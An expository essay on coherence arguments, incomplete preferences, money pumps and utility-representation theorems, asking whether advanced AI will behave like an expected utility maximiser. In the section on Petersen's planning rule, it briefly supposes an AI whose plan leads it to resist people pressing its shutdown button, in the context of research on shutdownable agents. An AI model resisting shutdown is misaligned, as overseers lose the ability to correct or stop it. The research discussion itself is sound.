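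These preferences over three holidays form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes. Maurice then ranks "home, having turned down Rome" first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and "home, having turned down the mountains". This ranking is transitive and seems to describe Maurice well.

The same move works for people who have no such justification. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. One can remove any cycle in which A beats B, B beats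 C and C beats A in the same way, by splitting A in two according to what else was available. If every such distinction is allowed, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adopts Broome's name for this result, the "emptiness problem".

If outcomes are split, someone with transitive preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back with the trip he started with. He has lost money even though his preferences over the four outcomes are transitive. Broome thinks the trader has cheated by turning the good way of staying at home into the bad one,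 which is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that if following the axioms is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it should protect them from this kind.

Filipović concludes that money pumps work only when the outcomes are things people can exchange, like holidays or shares. This is a problem for the coherence argument because Maurice's preferences seem reasonable even though they expose him to a loss when we describe the outcomes coarsely. Describing the outcomes more finely makes his preferences transitive, but transitivity then no longer protects him from a loss.

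### The Allais paradox and the price of a rescue

The same manoeuvre can rescue the independence axiom. The usual version of the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953 (he is no relation of Broome's holidaymaker) has two choices, each between an A and a B:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
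| 2A | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 2B | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. In the first choice they want the certain million. In the second they will probably get nothing either way, so they go for the bigger prize. Let nothing have utility 0. Choosing 1A requires:

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves:

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

Choosing 2B requires:

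0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

As in Yudkowsky's adapted version, the two requirements contradict each other, because the two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that A and B share. It is a chance of $1 million in the first choice and of nothing in the second, and independence requires people to disregard it.

Now suppose that getting nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. Call it a separate outcome and give it a utility of −2. Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million 1.2. The expected utilities are:

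1A: 1
1B: 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99
2A: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
2B: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

The usual choices now maximise expected utility, but so could any others, so no answer to Allais's two questions can count against expected utility theory. Even the least natural pair, 1B and 2A, which means gambling when a million is certain and playing safe when it isn't, maximises expected utility if $5 million has utility 1.05 and the new outcome has utility 0.8, as it might for someone who takes great pride in having gambled and lost.

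The theory makes some testable predictions again if the observer applies the same utilities to another choice. Suppose the person with a utility of −2 for the new outcome has to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.88, so this person should keep the million. Without the special disappointment, it would be 1.08, and the person should gamble. Somebody who accepts the gamble shows that these utilities are wrong, and an observer can save them only by splitting the outcomes again.

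The numbers also change what happens in Yudkowsky's switch game, where a person pays a penny to move the switch from A to B before the coin flip and another to move it back afterwards. Leaving the switch at A gives a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, worth 0.5. Moving it to B and leaving it there gives a 45 per cent chance of $5 million and a 5 per cent chance of losing when a certain $1 million was available, worth 0.45 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.44. A person who foresees this never pays the first penny, so the fear of disappointment doesn't justify paying both.

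Yudkowsky anticipated the appeal to feelings in his 2017 essay. He sees nothing mathematically improper in valuing the comfort of certainty, but he objects that it makes a person's feelings during the minute of decision more valuable than whatever they are deciding about. That may be fine for someone buying a stuffed toy, but less so when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. In the example above, with $5 million worth 1.2, the usual choices require the disappointment to be worse than a million dollars is good.

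### Limits on redescription

Broome's own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Herb fails this test if Volkswagen's presence on the list is no reason to think worse of Fiat, and the Allais rescue passes if disappointment is a good reason to avoid a gamble.

It isn't always clear how to apply the test, even to Maurice. Mamou takes it to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović reads Broome as allowing the distinction as long as staying at home would in fact be cowardly. Filipović also changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether he may count feeling silly as part of the outcome depends on whether it makes the outcome worse, but we can't decide that without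 first deciding whether his preference is reasonable, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

A more basic problem for forecasting AI is that Broome's principle concerns what it is rational to prefer, and a machine may prefer things for no good reason. If an AI system really did hate getting a Fiat when a Volkswagen was available, an observer who refused to count that as a separate outcome would predict its purchases badly.

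In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier wanted a test that leaves people free to care about whatever they like. As Filipović and Mamou describe it, the test asks Maurice to compare "home, having turned down Rome" with mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer he is turning down the mountains, not Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice. If he would prefer that to mountaineering, his preferences really are transitive. If he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle, the redescription is just an excuse.

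Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail the test. His Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but she has it because she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Asked Maurice's question, she would say that she prefers the mountains, and so fail. Splitting Rome instead of home repairs the test, but then somebody has to know which outcome to split, and Mamou thinks that checking every such comparison asks too much of people. Filipović objects that the test also lets unreasonable people pass. Herb can sincerely report that he prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, but his preferences still look just as circular.

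Dreier's test at least adds something that choices alone can't show. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly argues that a machine may act against whatever preferences it has inside, even if an observer can rationalise its behaviour as coherent. To use that, however, an observer would need a way to find those preferences other than watching what the machine does.

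Filipović prefers coarse outcomes. He counts only things that a person can choose and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. A stolen $100 can still differ from a gift of $100, since that difference doesn't depend on the other options. The drawback is that transitivity is no longer a universal requirement of rationality, because Maurice's preferences are reasonable and no utility function over three holidays can represent them. The rule also still allows the explanation that Ngo's traveller simply wanted a round trip, since people can choose and buy one whatever the alternatives.

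In the first comment under Ngo's essay, Wei Dai reads Yudkowsky as arguing that the optimisation process shaping an agent will notice and fix behaviour that is a clear loss by the process's own standards. Dai therefore proposes treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so histories that differ only in this way count as one outcome. No utility function over these outcomes can then score one exact sequence of twitches above the rest.

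This blocks Shah's construction, but the twitching robot still maximises a utility function that gives every category the same number, so the proposal also needs a limit on indifference. It also allows many distinctions, because it counts everything that any optimisation process is likely to care about. Some people enjoy a round trip for its own sake, so the traveller's circle remains a separate outcome and the $150 need not be a loss.

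A narrower version would treat two outcomes as different only if the process that selects or trains the particular agent distinguishes between them. If that process distinguishes outcomes only by money and final location, a traveller who pays $150 to end up back in San Francisco has done worse than one who stayed there. But someone would have to establish separately for each system which outcomes its process distinguishes. Dai found a version that was no longer vacuous, but wrote that he wasn't entirely sure what larger point it served.

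## Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

Once an observer has chosen a set of outcomes, such as fruit and cents, the forecast that advanced AI will be representable as a utility maximiser rules out some behaviour. The coherence argument for this forecast relies on the premise that any agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited for it and concluded that none of them proves it.

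### What the cited theorems prove

Neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor Leonard Savage's shows that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. Savage's theorem uses a different list of axioms and derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, like that of Yudkowsky's gambler with the coin, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

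The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise. It concerns agents that have to act without knowing what circumstances they are in. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing the weather, and the harvests are worth:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 4 |
| Oats | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin between rice and millet gives an average of 2 in either kind of year, which is more than oats give, so planting oats is a dominated strategy. An expected utility maximiser would never plant oats either. If p is the probability of a wet year, rice is worth 4p and millet 4(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 2. The theorem generalises this result by showing that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero. But the example assumes a number for every harvest, and the theorem applies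 only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't be used to show that an agent's preferences must have those properties.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and nobody can make money by leading it in a circle. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to go from Z back to X. Thornley agreed that this connects preferences to losses, but said it rules out only cyclic preferences. The commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. They eventually agreed about the mathematics, though the commenter thought it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to mention every condition.

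A money-pump argument can support stronger conclusions than these theorems because it adds premises about how an agent handles a series of choices, but those premises may be false. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to one against agents who violate continuity. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

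### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that has to pick one of two options may still have incomplete preferences. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would make them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better.

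No utility function can represent a gap in preferences. Suppose a person has no preference between an egg and an album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If having no preference means assigning equal utility, then u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg + $1) = u(album), so u(egg + $1) = u(egg). But the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

Preferences with gaps can still be orderly. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removed completeness from a standard list of axioms and found that preferences satisfying the remaining axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities. For example, suppose one utility function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, another gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and both value a dollar at 0.01. If a person prefers one thing to another only when both functions rank it higher, they prefer neither the egg nor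 the album to the other, and more than $500 would have to be added to one of them before they preferred it.

### The lost dollar

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less one dollar, and B the album. The agent has A and knows in advance that it faces two choices:

1. It can keep A, which ends the matter, or give it up.
2. If it gives A up, it must take either A-minus or B.

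The agent prefers A (the egg) to A-minus (the egg less a dollar), but has a gap between B (the album) and each of them. It might trade A for B, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It might then trade B for A-minus, because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. These trades are a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with the egg and a dollar less when it could have kept the egg for free.

In the fruit example, the trader preferred each swap to refusing it. Here the agent's preferences don't require it to take A-minus, so Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent can't take A-minus after giving up A, so it takes the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A or A-minus to the album.

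Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones.

Suppose the rule did force an agent to choose D when it preferred C. The rule must have excluded C because the agent had turned down something better, say A. By transitivity, A is also better than D, so an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned A down. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down.

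Critics objected to the assumption of foresight. One compared it to saying that you could always win at chess if you knew your opponent's moves. An agent that turns down X and Y without knowing what comes next may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of X and Y, and then it can't follow the rule. Thornley answers that a loss caused by ignorance need not mean the agent's preferences are defective. That seems right in this case, because an agent with a utility function would be just as badly off if it turned down X and Y in the hope of something better.

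A utility function does help an agent that has neither foresight nor memory. If the agent only makes trades that raise its utility, it can't end up worse off than it started. An agent with gaps might swap the egg for the album, forget the egg, and then swap the album for A-minus. But if it remembers the egg and can always refuse a trade, then under Thornley's rule it keeps the album and avoids the loss, even without foresight.

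### Gustafsson's four offers

Gustafsson agrees that the egg and the album are a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may only swap an album for an egg. But he had already rejected the idea behind Thornley's rule. He holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the egg is gone, the agent can't get it back, so its loss is no reason to avoid A-minus.

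An agent that accepts this principle can still protect itself by taking precautions. It can avoid any path that might lead to something worse than it could have now and can't lead to anything better. In the egg-and-album case, it keeps the egg. But the same caution costs it a dollar in another case, where it starts with the egg and may receive four offers:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
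|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | Egg |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, where there is a gap between the two options and it might take either. At offer 3, declining could therefore leave it with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might take either. At offer 1, declining could leave it with the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and couldn't get it anything it prefers. So it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept by declining all four offers.

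Thornley's rule prevents this loss too. An agent that has turned down the album won't take the album less $1, and one that has turned down the egg less $1 won't take the egg less $2. If the agent declines offer 1, it can therefore end up only with the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg less $1, and the egg is better, so the agent has no reason to pay.

One commenter also found the precaution implausible. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with a banana. At offer 3, the precaution would require them to prefer a banana to an apple that carries a tiny risk of turning out to be a slightly worse banana. It would make sense for that risk to settle the choice if they valued the apple and the banana equally, but being unable to compare two things is different from valuing them equally.

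Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on ten principles, though he shows that some can be dropped if one simply assumes the precaution. His dispute with Thornley is about whether options an agent has turned down may affect its later choices. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and he says that his argument against cyclic preferences isn't meant to show that avoiding them is useful. An AI that remembers the egg might be irrational by his standard, but it still keeps its dollar. The threat of losses therefore gives no reason to think that advanced AI will ignore the options it has turned down, and the forecast needs some other reason to think so.

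### John and David's pizza

An agent can also do badly by passing up gains. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had written that incomplete preferences don't necessarily lead to a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that he was wrong. They wrote the essay after Thornley proposed making AI systems safer by giving them a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and later, so that no small advantage would lead them to resist or seek shutdown.

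In their example, John and David share a pizza and get random offers to exchange it for one with another topping. They accept only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

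A contract could make them both better off. Suppose that over 100 evenings, with one offer an evening, they would have 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the first kind of swap, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his on the second. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They can therefore expect 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni and the same number of anchovy, a gain of 20 units of utility for each of them.

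Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of those two. The egg with a dollar, the egg without it, and the album fit this pattern. An agent that can bind or modify itself would therefore have a reason to complete its preferences, and so would a designer choosing the agent's preferences in advance.

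They present the argument as informal and point out several weaknesses in it. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They also have to agree on which offers are likely, or there may be no contract that suits them both. Critics add that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not work like a committee whose members have vetoes. A single agent could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without acting against any of its preferences.

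### Petersen's planning rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies formally to Wentworth and Lorell. His agent looks at the plans still open to it and discards any whose result it likes less than another's. It may follow any remaining plan unless another acceptable plan was better at an earlier stage. In the egg-and-album case, it can keep the egg or go for the album. If it goes for the album, it won't take A-minus at the second choice, because keeping the egg was a better plan at the start.

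Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if the agent is uncertain what will happen. The proof doesn't require full transitivity. It is enough that, when options form a circle in which each is at least as good as the next, the agent doesn't strictly prefer any of them to the next.

Such an agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and illustrates it with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice of the hay was still arbitrary. Wentworth replied in a comment that this just moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If the plan involves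 preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, the agent will resist people who try to press it. Petersen answered that what the agent could permissibly have chosen at the start still matters, because it shows where the agent lacks a preference.

The mule example assumes that the agent knows what choices might arise. Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for choices the agent had never considered. Suppose the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare options within a group but not across groups. Its choice will then always remain arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups. If the options are eggs and albums with various sums of money attached, there are two groups, so its choice remains arbitrary between at least two options.

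### How much protection an AI needs

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales accepts that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence but still rejects the argument about AI. One reason is that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and the same to avoid a 1 per cent chance or any smaller one. This isn't a guaranteed loss, and an AI might behave this way if it considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

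Bales also doubts that complete protection from money pumps would be worth the effort. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Such a person could often take the agent's money in another way, such as by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms would not prevent that. The effort of making the agent's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market.

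Some successful institutions are exploitable in theory. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but companies still use majority votes. An AI with a similar cycle might not want to build a successor without it. A successor that preferred X to Z would pay to replace Z with X, which the original AI would consider a waste, since it prefers Z to X.

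Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI, though perhaps not very far, towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations the AI is likely to meet. A more recent essay, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), cites a rule like Thornley's to argue that an AI can avoid exploitation without having preferences over every possible state of the world. It recommends arguing directly about which kinds of agent are easier to build and more competitive.

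### What a gap looks like from outside

If the outcomes are eggs, albums and dollars, an observer can test for a preferential gap. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. An experimenter could therefore offer three choices many times:

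| Choice | Indifferent agent | Agent with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Egg or album | Varies | Varies |
| Egg + $1 or album | Always egg + $1 | Varies |
| Egg + $1 or egg | Always egg + $1 | Always egg + $1 |

No utility function over these outcomes fits the last column. If an agent with a gap takes the album half the time in the second choice, the chance that it does so at least once in ten trials is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent.

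A careless agent might also take the album by mistake when the egg comes with a dollar. The third choice partly checks for this, because an agent that often overlooks a dollar should sometimes overlook it there too. The check is only partial because an extra dollar is easier to notice when everything else is the same.

A fixed habit can completely hide a gap in an agent's preferences. The agent with two utility functions needs more than $500 to close the gap between the egg and the album. If it always settles such cases in favour of the album, it will take the album until the egg comes with more than $500. Its choices will then exactly match those of an agent that has only the second function and values the album at $500 more than the egg. Petersen's agent poses a similar problem once it has settled on a plan. To find the gap, an observer would have to restart the agent many times and see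 whether it always picked the same plan.

The economists Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, allow for people who can't compare two options by giving each option an upper and a lower utility. They show that, with only aggregate data and a valid instrumental variable, researchers can reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. An instrumental variable here is roughly something that can affect which option people pick without affecting how much they value the options. They apply their methods to data from Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

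None of these tests can reveal a gap if the outcomes can be redescribed. If the album on the fourth trial is a different outcome from the album on the fifth, Shah's construction supplies a utility function that fits every choice. Gustafsson adopts a restriction much like Broome's, and argues that it makes "the egg less a dollar" and "the egg less a dollar when I could have kept the egg" the same outcome. An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the outcomes as eggs, albums and dollars before the first trial. An AI that then varied in the first two choices and always took the extra dollar in the third could not be represented as a utility maximiser over those outcomes, even if it followed Thornley's rule and never lost a dollar to a trader.

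## Restrictions that let behaviour fail the test

An experimenter who fixes the outcomes as eggs, albums and dollars before the first trial can't explain away a surprising choice by inventing new outcomes. But a utility function that assigns every outcome the same utility still fits any choice the agent makes. To rule anything out, we also have to say in advance which utility functions we allow and which choices count as data.

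Suppose we claim that an agent maximises some function from a particular class. Its choices refute the claim if no single function in the class makes all of them best. For the claim to be refutable, the class must exclude any function that gives all the agent's options the same expected utility, because every choice would maximise such a function.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a class contains only two functions, one ranking apples above bananas and the other bananas above apples, an agent that chooses between the fruits once can't fail the test, because one of the functions will fit. If the agent is offered the same choice twice and takes the apple first and the banana second, neither function fits. The test needs at least two choices that depend on the same utilities. If the agent's tastes can change between the two offers, the second choice depends on new utilities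 and the agent again can't fail.

Whether behaviour can fail the test depends on the options offered as well as the utility functions allowed. Suppose someone chooses between £1 and £1.01, then between £1.02 and £1.03, and so on. No sum appears twice, so if utility can rise or fall with every penny, any set of choices fits some utility function. If we allow only functions on which more money is better, the person can fail at the first choice by taking £1.

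### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) let utility depend only on the state of the world at one final moment. The agent sees the whole state at every step, each action leads to one definite next state, and the policy can depend on the time and the current state.

They prove that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. These are the policies whose choices contradict one another in a way that links all the final states. The proof has five steps:

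1. Work backwards from the end. Let V(s) at the final moment be the value of final state s. At any earlier moment, V(s) is the highest value among the states the agent can move to from s. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value available.
2. Suppose that at some moment the agent could move to either X or Y from two different states. From one it moves to X, which is optimal only if V(X) ≥ V(Y). From the other it moves to Y, which is optimal only if V(Y) ≥ V(X). Both moves are optimal only if V(X) = V(Y).
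3. Under an optimal policy, V(X) is the value of the final state that the agent eventually reaches from X, and likewise for Y. Those two final states must therefore have equal values.
4. Such equalities form chains. If one contradiction makes two final states equal and another makes the second equal to a third, all three are equal. When the chains connect every final state, only a constant utility function fits.
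5. If they don't, put final states that must be equal into groups. The agent's choices can't rank the groups in a circle, because all the groups in the circle would then have to be equal and would form one group. We can therefore put the groups in order and number them. The policy is optimal for those numbers, which are not all the same.

Suppose a robot can go from any of three rooms, A, B and C, to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Let a, b and c be the values of ending up in each room. If staying is optimal on the last step, then a ≥ b and a ≥ c, because a robot in A could have gone to B or C. Likewise, b ≥ a and b ≥ c for a robot in B, and c ≥ a and c ≥ b for a robot in C. Hence a = b = c, so the policy is optimal only for someone who doesn't care where the robot ends up.

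We can count how much the theorem excludes in this world. Earlier moves don't matter, because the robot can still reach any room on the last step. A rule for the last step gives a destination for each of the three rooms, so there are 3³ = 27 possible rules. Six of them send the robot to a different destination from each room, and these fit only if all three rooms have equal value. The other 21 also fit some unequal values. For example, if the robot stays in A when it is there but goes to B from B or C, then A and B could be equally good and C worse. If we also require that no two rooms have the same value, only the three rules that send the robot to the same room from every room pass.

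This proof involves no trader or money pump. Wentworth and Lorell offer it partly as an answer to people who say that nobody will try to exploit them in real life. Even if the agent's choices are only approximately optimal, contradictory choices still imply that the values are close together.

### Rewards along the way

The result holds only if the robot gets no rewards before the end. Suppose ending in A is worth 3 and ending in B or C is worth nothing, but the robot also gets 4 each time it stays where it is. On the last step, a robot in B gets 4 if it stays and 3 if it goes to A, so it should stay. As in Shah's construction, large enough rewards for the robot's actions can make any other policy optimal too.

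Wentworth and Lorell compare the situation to an electric field. Charges in the right places can produce a field of any shape, but in a region without charges only some shapes are possible, and one can recognise them without knowing where the charges are. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does in the time between the things it cares about. In the comments, Wentworth agrees that the argument still works with a few rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any.

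On this view, an agent whose choices contradict one another may still maximise some utility function, but that function must mostly concern things close to the agent's actions. For example, a robot that always stays put could be maximising a reward for staying, but it can't be working towards a preferred final room. The claim is about utility over particular things, so the usual criticism that everything maximises something does not apply.

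The theorem is a "toy" mainly because it involves no uncertainty. Random results for the agent's actions would be fairly easy to add. But real agents can't see the whole state of the world, and the proof fails for such an agent because it has to choose based on what it has observed and no longer has a value for each earlier state to compare. It may also have to store information in the world, such as by writing a note.

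### Behaviour in situations that never arise

An observer who watches the robot start in B sees it stay in B until the end. This fits a utility function that gives B a value of 1 and the other rooms 0. To find the contradiction, the observer also has to know what the robot would have done in A and C. Knowing its behaviour in only two rooms isn't enough, because a robot that stays in A when it starts there and in B when it starts there may value the two equally and value C less.

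The test therefore needs the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. For a small program, an experimenter can get this by saving a copy and starting it in each room. Nobody can put a complicated AI system in every situation it might meet, but researchers can restart it in many of them. With a person, researchers can only make a series of offers and assume that the person's tastes don't change between offers.

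A commenter on the theorem pointed out a case in which no policy fails. Suppose the agent always starts in the same state and only one path leads to each other state. Whatever the agent does, it has taken the only path to where it ended up, so it may have wanted to go there. Wentworth agreed. The theorem rules out a policy only when there are different ways of reaching the same choice.

Another commenter gave the example of a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B. An agent that chooses A if it came in at the front and B if it came in at the side contradicts itself, unless the rooms are equally good. But if the final state also includes the door the agent used, there are four final states, and each door leads to a choice between a different two. The agent can then prefer A after the front door and B after the side door without contradiction.

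One commenter pointed out that every action in the real world leaves traces, so a preference for never using one's little finger could in principle be a very complicated preference about where each air molecule will be in 2050. The commenter considered this an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result. Someone who cares what a ledger says in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If the ledger were impossible to alter, a preference about its contents would be a preference about the whole history. Wentworth replied that the theorem applies to agents that can see the entire state, which nobody can do at the level of molecules.

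### Whether final states assume the conclusion

The last step of the theorem's proof constructs values from the agent's choices, but the theorem assumes that the agent could attach value only to final states. Shah and Ngo disputed this assumption. The theorem's critics are therefore only partly right when they object that it begins by giving the agent values for final states, whereas a coherence theorem should start with preferences and show that they amount to a utility function.

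One commenter asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to come from this restricted class. Wentworth's older answer was that people will train AI systems to use money and other resources efficiently, because people care about those resources and can easily measure them. He now prefers to answer that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave approximately like a maximiser of utility over things far away from it, whatever those things are.

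The commenter doubted both. A system can prefer some distant results to others without a complete ranking of them, and it can care about both the future and how it gets there. For example, it might want to finish a bridge by next year and never lie to the planning office. The rewards for honesty would then occur at every step, and the theorem would imply little about how the system behaves in meetings with that office.

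Someone who wants to use the theorem in a forecast about AI therefore needs separate evidence that the system will care mainly about distant results. With that evidence, they can predict that if the system could reach the same two results from different starting points, it won't pursue one from one starting point and the other from another unless it values them equally. Another participant suggested starting with the claim that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, then discussing whether people are likely to build them.

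### Afriat's theorem

Economists had faced the same problem with shoppers. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases. Economists usually add the restriction that shoppers prefer having more. This lets purchases fail the test, because a shopper who takes one bundle when another is cheaper could have bought the cheaper one and had money left for more of everything.

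Suppose there are two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, a buyer takes two units of the first good and four of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, the same buyer takes (4, 2). The costs are:

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

On the first occasion, the buyer could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left, enough for another unit of the second good, making (4, 3). The buyer chose (2, 4) instead, so (2, 4) must be at least as good as (4, 3), which is better than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that (4, 2) is better than (2, 4). No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both purchases. The buyer could have had the same two bundles for 16 instead of 20 by buying them in the opposite order.

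With more purchases, a contradiction can involve several bundles. One bundle is "revealed preferred" to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, and "strictly revealed preferred" if the other cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains at least one strict preference.

Sydney Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, is that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good fits all of them. Checking this doesn't require a search through all possible functions. It is enough to find a number uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, roughly the utility of an extra unit of money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

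uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t)

For the two purchases above, this gives:

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁
u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

If the buyer had taken (2, 6) on the second occasion, the purchases would have passed. That bundle also costs 10 at the second prices, but it would have cost 14 at the first prices, when the buyer spent only 10. We can set u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3 and both λs to 1. Afriat's method then produces a utility function for x units of the first good and y of the second:

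U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 10 and 2x + y − 7

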